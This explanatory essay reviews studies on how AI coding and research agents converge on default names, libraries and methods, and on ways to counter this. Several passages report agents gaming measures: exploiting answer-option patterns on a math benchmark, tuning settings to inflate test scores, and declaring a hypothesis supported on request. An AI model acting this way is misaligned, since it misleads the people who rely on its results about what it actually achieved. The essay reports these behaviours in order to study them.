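New projects seem to be converging in at least one small respect, their naming style. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, studied how programmers name functions, parameters and variables in GitHub projects created between 2015 and September 2025. They described each project by 27 features, such as average name length and the share of names written with underscores, and measured the average distance between projects created in the same quarter.

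In Python, that distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell in the most recent projects in JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust, although TypeScript projects had been growing more varied for years before that. Projects whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool used longer names in their code and, in most of the languages, used the language's already common naming style more often. In Python, for example, 80% of their function names used underscores, compared with 73% in other projects.

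The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but Tamura and Tsugawa don't claim that AI caused the change. Code-formatting tools and changing fashions could have contributed. The researchers also collected the code in 2025 and 2026, so the older projects had more time to change. *code_transformed* (2025) adds some evidence that AI was involved, because it found naming habits on GitHub moving towards those of language models. For instance, single-letter variable names, which most models avoid, became less common.

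This kind of convergence may be harmless or even helpful, since consistent names make unfamiliar code easier to read. Local habits have also survived, since in every language except Rust, projects whose owners had worked together or shared collaborators still used more similar names than projects whose owners were less closely connected.

Project names show more clearly how a shared model produces the same result in many places. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) asked 19 models for name suggestions in 505 runs. Nine of the models answered all ten briefs five times each, with ten names per answer, for a total of 450 names per brief. The 450 names for a tool that watches log files included only 128 distinct names. All nine models suggested "Ledgerly" for an invoicing service.

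Schipper then counted 803 GitHub repositories called Ledgerly created in 2026, up from 10. The general boom in new software is unlikely to explain an 80-fold rise, since Goedecke's highest estimate of that boom is 20-fold. Popularity doesn't explain it either, because a name becomes less useful as more people take it. The most likely explanation is that many people with similar ideas asked similar models. In February, Schipper had named a word game Glyphfall, which no GitHub repository had been called before 2026. Fifteen repositories now use the name, and two of the other developers told Schipper that an AI had suggested it.

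We can't tell from the count how many of the 803 names came from a model, and some of the repositories may be copies or exercises. Unlike a library, a name also doesn't have to work with the rest of a program. But the count shows that a default can spread without a feedback loop, because people don't have to copy each other if they all get the same answer. The effect was strongest for specific briefs. When Schipper asked only for names for "an indie game", the models gave 285 different ones. If the same is true of technical choices, they will be most alike among products that do nearly the same job.

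The best evidence against narrowing comes from Daniotti and colleagues, who compared the same US developers at times when they used AI more and times when they used it less. At the average level of AI use in late 2024, developers tried about 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries than they would have without AI. Developers could still be converging if they were all adding the same fashionable libraries, but the researchers report that they also used more combinations that nobody had used before.

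That finding covers only Python and dates from before coding agents were common, when people usually chose their own libraries and asked a model for help using them. An assistant that makes an unfamiliar library easier to use may increase variety, while an agent that chooses the library may reduce it. Repeating the analysis on projects from 2026 would help settle this, especially if it separated the agents' choices from the developers'.

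### One flaw in many systems

Concentration changes how the damage from flaws is distributed, even if it doesn't change the average. Suppose 10,000 projects each need a certain kind of library, and each library of that kind has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all the projects use the same library, there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 are exposed at once. If they are spread evenly over ten libraries with independent flaws, there is a 40% chance that at least one library has a flaw, but usually only 1,000 projects will then be exposed. The expected number of exposed projects is 500 in both cases.

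A flaw in 10,000 systems is harder to deal with than ten smaller problems in different years, because everyone needs help at the same time and attackers gain more from a single discovery. But more people look for flaws in a popular library, and one new release can fix a flaw for everybody. Popularity could therefore raise or lower the 5%.

The March 2026 attack on axios shows the danger of many projects installing the same package. But axios was very popular long before coding agents, so the case doesn't show that agents' defaults have made such attacks worse. A similar attack on a package that got most of its users through agents would be stronger evidence.

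The closest measurements are of the versions agents choose. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes made by agents and people. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. On the researchers' measure of net security impact, the agents' changes scored −98 and the people's +1,316, so agents made security slightly worse overall while people improved it. Part of that difference could reflect the work each group was doing, since a person who sets out to replace vulnerable packages will score well.

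If many agents choose the same outdated version of a package, any flaw in it will reach many projects even if a safe version is available. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that three quarters of new dependencies came with a stated version or range of versions. This is good practice, and fixing an exact version would keep out malicious releases like those of axios, but it also keeps a known flaw in place until somebody updates the project.

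Projects can also share a weakness without sharing a package, as with the missing login limits in Amplifying's security tests. A library's maintainers can fix a flaw for all its users with one release, but each of these applications needs its own repair. This matters more as newer Claude models write more of the code themselves, because the owners of a custom login system won't receive a warning when someone finds the same flaw in another.

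## Checking research code and research ideas for the same habit

An app still works when an agent adds a database it doesn't need, but in research a default method can change the answer. If an agent always fits the same kind of statistical model, its finding is only as good as that model's fit to the data, and a reader who sees a single number can't tell how much it depended on the choice of model. A default can also make failures misleading. If twenty attempts to improve a training method fail and all of them used the same idea, they show only that this idea didn't work, not that little improvement is possible.

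With agents, a researcher can easily run a study twenty times and report that the runs agree. That agreement is weaker evidence if the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

### What twenty similar runs are worth

The correction for repeats of one wording also applies to repeated studies. If the errors of any two runs have correlation *ρ*, then *n* runs carry as much information as

*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

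independent ones. For 20 runs with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

Each run's error has two parts. All the runs share one part because they use the same method, while the other is specific to each run, such as the effect of random starting values. When the correlation between runs' errors is 0.5, each part accounts for half the variance. Averaging more runs shrinks only the specific part.

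| Correlation between errors | Worth of 20 runs | Worth of unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The spread of the results doesn't show the shared error, because it reflects only the part of the error specific to each run. If each run's error has a standard deviation of 1 and *ρ* is 0.5, a researcher who treats the 20 runs as independent will calculate a standard error of about 0.16, when the true value is 0.72.

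Varying the method helps more than adding runs. If the 20 runs use five methods, with four runs each, and the errors shared by runs of one method are unrelated to those of the other methods, the 20 runs provide as much information as 8 independent ones. A fault in the data would still affect all 20 runs.

### One recipe under many names

In *ResearchGym* (2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan tested whether agents could improve on recent AI research. They chose five papers that conferences had singled out in 2025 and gave agents each paper's data, scoring code and older methods for comparison, but removed the paper's own method. The agents had to invent a method that beat the older ones. The five tasks had 39 parts in total. The researchers blocked 160 web addresses that could have revealed the answers.

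GPT-5 ran three times per task in a simple harness, with limits of $10 and 12 hours per run. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex tried each task once, with limits of $20 and 24 hours. GPT-5 beat the best older method in only 1 of 15 runs. These models are about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the comparison of ideas is still useful.

One task was continual learning, which means training a model on tasks in sequence without letting it forget the earlier ones. In more than 20 runs, every method combined the same two components.

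The first was a low-rank adapter. Suppose part of a model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. Training keeps these million weights fixed and learns a correction to them. The correction is the product of a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers.

The other ingredient was a penalty on changing important weights. While the model learns a new task, the method adds

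*λ* Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

to the error that training tries to reduce. Here *w*ᵢ\* is a weight's value after the earlier tasks, *F*ᵢ estimates how much those tasks depended on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The model can change unimportant weights cheaply but pays heavily for changing the others.

The other tasks showed similar convergence. For example, four of five methods for explaining predictions about time series were variants of integrated gradients, an established technique.

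### How far the supplied material steered the agents

The continual-learning task came from a paper on SD-LoRA, a method based on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Garikaparthi and colleagues removed what was specific to SD-LoRA but kept general adapter code because the older methods needed it, and they acknowledge that this code could bias agents. The strongest older method in the agents' instructions, InfLoRA, also used adapters. The instructions even included a hint to "leverage LoRa based or inspired techniques".

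The adapters are therefore weak evidence of a habit. The penalty is better evidence, since it wasn't in the hint. However, the agents were also told to use a method that stores no examples from earlier tasks, which rules out one obvious alternative, retraining on a sample of the old data. A paired test could separate habit from steering by removing the hint and the adapter code, then checking whether the agents still choose the same recipe.

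Convergence also doesn't prove that the recipe was a poor choice. The human solution, SD-LoRA, uses adapters too, and the one for the time-series task is a variant of integrated gradients. In that task, one GPT-5 run beat the human method by 0.589 to 0.463 on the main measure.

Telling GPT-5 the central idea of SD-LoRA wasn't enough for it to match the published method, either. With that help, it reached 78.5% accuracy on the main continual-learning test, compared with about 80% in its best run without help and 88% for the published method. GPT-5's three ordinary runs shared a recipe but had very different scores, mainly because only one of them fixed its numerical errors, so runs can vary widely in score even when their ideas are similar.

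Garikaparthi and colleagues had no group of human researchers attempting the same tasks, so we can't tell whether people would have varied more.

### Forty agent runs and twenty human teams

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) did have a human comparison. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

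In June 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues reported giving the question and data to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent ran 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. In every run, it planned an analysis, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of 20 randomly drawn human teams.

A single run or team could fit many statistical models, each with its own combination of countries, years, outcomes and other choices. To compare two models, the researchers counted how many of 174 possible choices appeared in both and divided that by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical models score 1.

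| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fitted | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity of two models in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Estimates not clearly different from zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly negative estimates | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significantly positive estimates | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

The researchers conclude that agents did not collapse onto one strategy, and that Codex matched the human teams' diversity while Claude Code exceeded it. The evidence for Claude Code is good, because it fitted about three times as many models as the human teams and its models were about as varied as theirs. The claim about Codex is based on the number of models it fitted, but those models were much more alike than the human teams' models. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and logistic regression, a common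 alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, in almost none.

Both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. Half of Claude Code's runs and 30% of Codex's used the 13 countries from an influential earlier study, compared with 25% of human teams. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of human teams. The agents' folder contained the earlier study's country file, which may have influenced this choice too.

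The agents were more thorough in other respects. In 90% of its plans, Claude Code proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out each time, a check that none of the sampled human plans mentioned.

Some habits appeared in only one agent. Claude Code usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving in its main statistical model. Codex and every sampled human team put them in separate models. Someone who saw only one Claude Code run could easily mistake its choice for standard practice.

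The agents' estimates were distributed much like the human teams' for most individual outcomes. But both agents differed from the humans in the same direction on a combined scale of support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both built the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions. Someone comparing the two agents only with each other would have missed this shared default.

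The study covers one question and two agents. Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on these attitudes, so agreement with the human teams can't establish accuracy, and the study can't measure how strongly the runs' errors correlate. Still, it is direct evidence that repeated runs of an agent don't always produce the same analysis.

A second experiment supports this. The researchers asked the agents to reproduce 72 published numbers from the earlier study. Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% of them and Codex 78%, but the agents almost never matched the exact values. The original study had not documented four decisions about preparing the data, and the agents made them differently from run to run. Once the agents had the original code, they reproduced every number that the code produced.

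The agents' conclusions were easier to change than their estimates. When the researchers told the agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its share of significantly negative estimates rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. Codex declared support in 5 runs, up from 3. Claude Code often set no rule for what would count as support, and it declared support in at least 10 of the 12 runs without one. This is a reason to check whether the agent set such a rule before it saw the results.

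### Groups of agents

A team might try to get more varied ideas by having several agents discuss a problem. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. The agents, most of which ran on DeepSeek-V3, played roles such as senior expert or junior researcher, discussed a topic, and then wrote one proposal per session.

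Counting distinct ideas requires some allowance for how evenly the proposals are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of proposals that use idea *i*, the effective number of ideas is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

If twenty proposals are split evenly among four ideas, the effective number of ideas is 4. If 17 of them use the same idea and the other three each use a different one, the number falls to 1.8. Chen, Tong and colleagues used a version of this formula called the Vendi score, which is calculated from the similarity between texts, so nobody has to sort them into groups. The Vendi score matched human experts' judgments of which set was more diverse 87% of the time.

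Increasing the number of agents from three to seven added little variety. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct ideas, rose from about 3.1 to about 3.3. These totals come from multiplying the per-agent scores, 1.03 and 0.47, by the number of agents.

The structure of the group mattered more. Groups of junior researchers with no leader scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A language model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher in quality, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the junior groups. When everyone could speak as equals, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones, so seniority alone doesn't explain the gap.

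Ideas were most varied at the start when each agent wrote down its own before reading anyone else's, and splitting the group into smaller ones made disagreement last longer. This fits the arithmetic of correlated errors, since agents that have read each other's ideas are no longer independent. But GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement tested, perhaps because of the mode collapse that post-training can cause. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know whether the more varied groups would have made more discoveries.

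### Widening the search

Another approach is to have a separate model generate the ideas. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent call an adviser model for help when its progress stalled. They tested this on 51 machine-learning competitions, scaling scores so that 0 is the worst human entry and 100 the best. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both agent and adviser, the average score rose from 50.6 to 58.5.

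About half of the adviser's benefit may have come from telling the agent to continue. On 22 easier competitions, the agent scored 69.7 alone and 80.1 with a real adviser. It scored 75.0 with an adviser that always replied "Keep improving the performance of your solution". An adviser that said it had no suggestions didn't help.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give advice, rewarding it when an idea improved the result. The average score on the 51 competitions rose from 53.2 to 58.4. The trained adviser suggested new input features more often and changes to the model less often. Its ideas were not noticeably more varied, at least by these broad categories. The effective number of idea types, by the formula above, was about 5 out of a possible 6 both before and after training.

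Variety across a research community is a separate problem, because many people may receive the same good suggestion. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku for one research idea for each of 24 researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. The answers contained 22 distinct ideas, and both repeats were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. That is little duplication, but a similarity score can miss repeats that describe the same method in different words.

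Their remedy is to generate several ideas for each researcher and choose among them for the whole community. Each idea gets a score for how well it suits the researcher, minus a penalty for resembling an idea already chosen for somebody else. For 95 researchers, this reduced the average similarity between an idea and its closest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9% of the suitability score. The suitability scores came from a language model, and again nobody carried out the ideas.

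### What agents find when they can measure

Agents rely less on default solutions when they can test many ideas and learn from the results. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues had agents improve the code for training three small AI models. The agents ran 1,197 trials without human help. Each specialist worked on one part of the recipe, such as the data or the optimizer, and read a shared record of earlier successes and failures.

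All three recipes improved. A small language model's score on a set of standard tests rose by 38.7%. One agent noticed that part of the code was slow and replaced it, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Training time for an image classifier fell by 4.6%, and the error of a language model with a tight size limit fell by 0.8%.

For the size-limited model, the researchers also compared four ways of organizing the agents, with 200 trials each:

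| Organization | Effective number of ideas | Best error (1.0810 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 135 | 1.0731 |
| Ten specialists without a shared record | 122 | 1.0774 |
| Ten agents with identical instructions and a shared record | 41 | 1.0745 |
| One agent | 62 | 1.0754 |

Ten agents with identical instructions produced fewer distinct ideas than one agent working alone. The specialists without a shared record had plenty of ideas but the worst result, so variety wasn't enough without feedback. Each arrangement was run only once, so small differences in error could be chance. The researchers also grouped ideas by the words in their descriptions, which may overstate variety. They say the agents combined known techniques and invented nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

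In *A-Train* (November 2026), Chen, Fan and colleagues gave Claude Code up to 20 hours of working time to speed up a model's training without making the model worse. In four searches, each with a fixed model and fixed hardware, the new code reached the required quality 3.8 to 14.1 times as fast as tuned standard code, on data that the agent had never seen. In the 14.1-fold case, the new code was 3.5 times as fast as torchtitan, a more specialized training framework.

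One of the agent's inventions reduces rounding error. The hardware can save time by storing numbers in only four bits, but each group of 16 numbers then has to share one scale, so a single large number makes the other 15 very inaccurate. The agent sorted the data so that numbers of similar size fell into the same group, which cut the error in one calculation from 25% to 9.3%. The calculation is a sum, so reordering the data doesn't change the exact answer. Sorting changes the underlying work, unlike the caches and fast paths of shortcut bias.

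In early tests, agents spent much of their time adjusting settings such as the learning rate, which improved the score on the test data without producing code that others could reuse. To prevent this, the researchers took those settings out of the agents' control in the final system. They also hid the evaluation examples and used a separate program to measure the results.

The agents in ResearchGym could also score their own work, so feedback alone can't explain why Ning and colleagues' agents did better. The ResearchGym agents made only about eight attempts at the main part of each task, while Ning and colleagues ran between 97 and 900 trials per recipe. But GPT-5's results didn't improve when Garikaparthi and colleagues gave its best runs another 12 hours and $10. Newer models, a better record of past trials and tasks that allow many quick tests may all have contributed, and no experiment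 has separated their effects.

### Counting the distinct methods

A reader of agent-made research can check for a shared recipe without rerunning anything. The first step is to ignore the names of the methods and list what each one does. Four of the continual-learning methods in ResearchGym look like this:

| Name | Low-rank adapter | Penalty on changing important weights | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
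| SACL | Yes | Yes | Keeps outputs and internal features close to the old model's |
| ELoRA | Yes | Yes | Keeps outputs and internal features close to the old model's |
| CoSiLoRA | Yes | Yes | Keeps features close to the old model's and steers updates away from earlier tasks |
| RS-LoRA | Yes | Yes | Discourages overlap within the adapters |

Next, cross out anything that the instructions or starting code supplied. Here that removes the adapters, and the four methods still share the penalty.

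The final count depends on the claim. Including the additions, there are three distinct recipes, enough to compare versions of this approach. But if these runs are used to claim that continual learning is hard to improve, the count is one, because all four methods would fail together if the penalty didn't suit the problem.

The same check works for data analysis. The list should include the data source, the sample, the outcome, the type of statistical model and the rule for reaching a conclusion. Forty analyses that all use the same 13 countries test only one choice of sample, however much they differ elsewhere. If every run shares an ingredient that the task didn't require, the most informative next run is one that isn't allowed to use it.

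## Keeping a default from passing unexamined

A coding agent makes dozens of choices in an afternoon, and nobody can examine them all. A check is worthwhile when the chance of a misfit times the hours of rework it would cause exceeds the hours the check would take. If a choice has a 5% chance of causing 40 hours of rework, the expected loss is 2 hours, so a check that is certain to find the problem is worth up to 2 hours. A check that would find only half of such problems is worth up to 1 hour.

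How much work a misfit creates depends largely on how hard the choice is to reverse. The hours below are invented figures for a small business application, with a 5% chance of a misfit in every row.

| Choice | What reversing it involves | Rework | Worth spending on a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data model (what the program stores, and in what form) | Converting every record; information that nobody stored is lost | 120 hours | 6 hours |
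| Programming language | Rewriting the program | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Interface that other people's programs use | Persuading every user to change their program | 60 hours | 3 hours |
| Database or hosting platform | Moving live data and rewriting queries | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| Library used in one part of the program | Rewriting that part | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cache | Deleting it and timing the program again | 1 hour | 3 minutes |
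| Formatting | Running an automatic formatter | 6 minutes | Under a minute |

Some choices are easy to reverse but do damage before anyone notices them. A developer can delete a silent fallback in minutes, but by then it may have spoiled a month of results. A missing limit on login attempts is also easy to fix, but attackers may break into accounts first. An assessment of a default should count this damage as well as the rework.

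### Stating constraints in the request

The easiest measure is to put the deciding facts in the request, such as the number of users, the amount of data and where the program will run. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) tested a version of this on 50 Python tasks typical of finance, insurance and healthcare. Five models from different companies did each task twice, once from the task description alone and once with a fixed 267-word specification before it. The specification included rules such as storing money as exact decimals or whole cents, and ensuring that a repeated payment request doesn't charge a customer twice. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and analysis in advance and kept the first output from every run. Nine small programs then searched the code for specific defects.

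| Type of task | Defects without the specification | Defects with it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 66 | 8 |
| Repeated requests | 32 | 2 |
| Dates and times | 31 | 5 |
| Login and access | 19 | 8 |
| All tasks | 148 | 23 |

All five models produced fewer defects with the specification, and the drop was largest for the models that had the most defects without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 44 defects to 9, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 12 to 4. An independent security scanner found 53 medium or serious problems without the specification and 11 with it.

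This is good evidence that stating a constraint changes the code in that respect. Dhuri ran no functional tests, however, so we don't know whether the programs worked. The models also answered in a single reply, without a harness. Some of the gain may have come from the longer prompt making the models reason more. Dhuri cites an experiment by Garg in which asking a model to reason first, without any specification, reproduced much of the benefit on easy tasks.

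Adding more constraints can make an agent perform worse. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* cites an experiment by Dente and colleagues in which adding architectural constraints to a fixed specification lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks. A request should therefore state the few facts that the important choices depend on. Facts are usually more useful than solutions, because a fact such as "twelve users on one office computer" can guide decisions the user never thought of, while an instruction such as "use SQLite" settles only the choice of database.

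Experience reports help mainly by showing what people forget to specify. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to build a shared learning platform and a tool for searching academic documents. The generated code usually lacked rules for separating one project's data from another's unless the prompts specified them. Stating a requirement didn't always work. Early code updated the learning platform's memory while users waited, although the requirements called for background processing. The team assessed its own work from its own records, with no comparison group.

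Much of the wider literature is of this kind. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources on building software by describing it to a model. Of the 146 that dealt directly with the practice, 54 were empirical studies and 45 were experience reports. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* that teams should treat specifications as contracts with their agents, but they know of no peer-reviewed study that has measured the effects of doing so.

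### Asking before building

Users often don't know which facts matter, so a team can tell the agent to ask for them before it writes any code. Agents sometimes ask unprompted, but Claude Code rarely did in Ong and Vikati's February study.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) used 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000, to test the effect of letting a coding agent ask questions. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then built the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also tried the tasks without questions and, separately, with the full requirements supplied at the start.

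| Tasks that passed every acceptance test | No questions | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the performance lost to missing information. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary work. The tests relied on details an agent could hardly guess, such as how to start the program and how to format its output, and the instructions told the agents to ask about them. A third model also checked the simulated client's answers for accuracy, whereas real clients' answers are rarely checked. The tests measured the program's behaviour and left its internal design to the agent, so the results don't show whether asking leads to a better choice of database or framework.

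*Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that asking too many questions can waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant information. A reasonable instruction is for the agent to ask at most three questions whose answers could change the data model, language, database or hosting, and to explain what it would choose for each possible answer.

Asking the user achieves nothing if they reply "whatever you think is best", because the agent then falls back on its default. The agent can also misunderstand a good answer. In Li and colleagues' study, agents misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. Having the agent restate the answers before it starts would expose some of these errors.

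### Comparing alternatives and recording the decision

For a choice near the top of the table, the agent should propose two or three options and state the condition under which each would be best. The user can check a condition such as "best if the program runs on more than one machine", whereas a list of advantages and disadvantages could apply to almost any project.

Twist and colleagues' experiment suggests that comparing options first can change what a model builds. Two models usually wrote in the language they had ranked first once the researchers told them to use their ranking. The experiment used older models without a harness and covered only programming languages. Reading a comparison takes a few minutes. The comparison fails if the agent pads the list with options that nobody would choose, or if the order of the list influences the recommendation. Asking again in a new session with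 the order reversed is a quick way to test whether the order matters.

The team should then record, in a few lines kept with the code, what it chose, which facts the choice depends on, what it rejected and what would make it reconsider. Díaz and colleagues point out that the reasons for agent-written code often exist only in a chat log, so a reviewer can assess just the code. A record makes the choice easier to check later, though it doesn't improve the choice itself.

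A record can also be wrong, since an agent may write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. A paired test that changes the fact given as the reason can reveal this. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* describes a plan to measure whether Claude Code and Codex, when told to disclose the libraries they add, list them completely and accurately.

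### Rules in instruction files

A team can put constraints that apply to every task in an instruction file. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* found that 90.1% of agents' choices followed the file when it contradicted the existing code. Zhu and colleagues found that agents usually copy existing code when nothing contradicts it. A written rule can therefore override both the agent's default and the example in the code.

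Agents follow a rule less reliably when it goes against their defaults. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with rules to follow. It identified many of the rules that opposed the models' defaults by running tasks without the rule, and labelled the rest by judgment. Every model followed these rules less often than rules overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Rules that opposed defaults made up about half of the compliance judgments, so the average gap between them and the other rules was about twice as large, roughly 12 points. The best model broke about one in five of the rules that opposed defaults.

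An agent that follows a rule doesn't necessarily produce better software. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on tasks from real Python projects, with and without instruction files. Files written by agents did not improve the success rate and raised costs by 20% to 23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Dhuri, 2026) also found no general benefit in 288 runs.

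The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study used the tools that the instruction files named. They ran uv, which installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of that difference may arise because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project already uses it. But on the same tasks, the agents used more project-specific tools with the file than without it. An instruction file is therefore a good way to enforce a choice that a team has already examined, but not a good way to make an agent more capable in general.

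More text in an instruction file isn't necessarily better. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, had two models rebuild five tiny Python libraries from instruction files that together covered every combination of five kinds of information. Including all five did not reliably improve the code. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that common advice on length, such as keeping a file under about 300 lines, lacks support from controlled tests.

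Rules seem to work best when someone can check them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied an agent that helps people reflect, not a coding agent. The agent kept to a two-sentence limit in 72% of its replies but did not follow instructions about its manner, such as not being too agreeable. For a coding agent, "avoid over-engineering" resembles an instruction about manner, whereas a program can check "add no library without a decision record" before accepting a change.

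Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used programs of this kind on 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. The agents followed instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. These are field data, so the agents may have done some of the same things without the instructions. An earlier survey cited in the paper found that only 14.5% of instruction files mention performance and the same share mention security, so many teams leave those choices to the agent.

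Instruction files also go out of date. In the stale-file experiment, Claude Code reported the conflict between file and code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex changed working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those it broke the project's tests. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code in a conflict and report the inconsistency, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The experiment covered only outdated files. When a team is replacing an old library, the file may be right and most of the code out of date, and the same sentence would then lead agents to keep using the old library.

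Automatic enforcement needs upkeep too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's account of 118 agent failures, describes a safeguard whose false alarm came back weeks later.

### Measurements and second opinions

An optimization should come with the profile that led to it and timings from before and after the change. This takes machine time and some work to build a realistic workload, but it can reveal an optimization that doesn't make the code faster.

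A clear measure may matter more than advice on how to search for improvements. In *AGL-SKILL* (November 2026), Tsui, Zhang and Yang had Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot improve a smaller agent on five benchmarks, with budgets of $5 to $25 per run. The optimizing agents could edit the smaller agent's prompts, tools and code, and test it on practice examples. Some received only the task, while others also received a guide to optimization, or instructions to work in two phases, use helper agents or build competing versions.

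The guided agents reached the same solutions as the unguided ones, but slightly less often. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, nearly every unguided run replaced the language model with a fixed program. About two thirds of the two-phase runs and half of the runs with helper agents did the same. The average final score across the five benchmarks was 0.74 without the guide and 0.73 with it.

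These agents already had practice examples with known answers and a single score to improve, so advice about how to work could add little. Dhuri's specification instead gave the models the requirements the result had to meet. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that a request should describe the problem's requirements before it describes how to work.

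In most of the same experiment's runs on a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, the agent answered some questions using only patterns in the answer options. This raised its score without improving its mathematics. Similarly, an agent told only to reduce running time could write code that is faster but gives wrong results on some inputs, so the measurement has to include correctness on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

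A second model can review the first model's choice. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an assistant that can switch models during a task, so that one company's model writes a change and another's rereads it, runs the tests and compares it with the request. Sen reports this as a working practice and didn't test the review separately. The review requires another model run and can miss any default that both models share. Ong and Vikati's July comparison suggests that shared defaults are common. The reviewing model should therefore receive the requirements before the solution, and give the option it would have chosen. If it is asked only whether the code is correct, it may approve code that works but doesn't fit the requirements.

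People can judge things that neither model has information about, such as what the team can maintain, but their time is scarce. Díaz and colleagues cite a report on more than 10,000 developers in which AI adoption was associated with 98% more accepted changes and 91% longer review times. It makes sense to reserve human review for choices that are hard to reverse or can do hidden damage.

### What developers of models can change

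Benchmarks that score only whether tests pass give developers little reason to improve an agent's choices. Li and colleagues score the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the software it writes. The two scores usually rise together, but for 6% to 8% of individual requirements, the agent explained the requirement correctly and still failed the tests for it. Huang and colleagues report a separate score for compliance with rules that oppose defaults, which makes it harder for a model to earn credit for what it would have done anyway.

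A benchmark could also score technical choices in pairs. Each pair would contain two versions of a task with different best options, and an agent would get credit only if it chose well in both. An agent that always picks the same option would get half the individual tasks right but score zero on the pairs.

Similar pairs could be useful in training because they show how a changed requirement leads to a different solution. They would address the problem more directly than simply adding more varied examples, which might show models less common tools but wouldn't teach them when to use those tools. Karouzos and colleagues also found that a broader set of examples did not make Olmo 3's outputs more varied in the end.

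Developers can also train models to recognise when they need more information. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) responded to 85.6% of vague instructions by asking a question first. Across both vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of cases. The stale-file study proposes training models to check an instruction file's descriptions of the code against the code itself.

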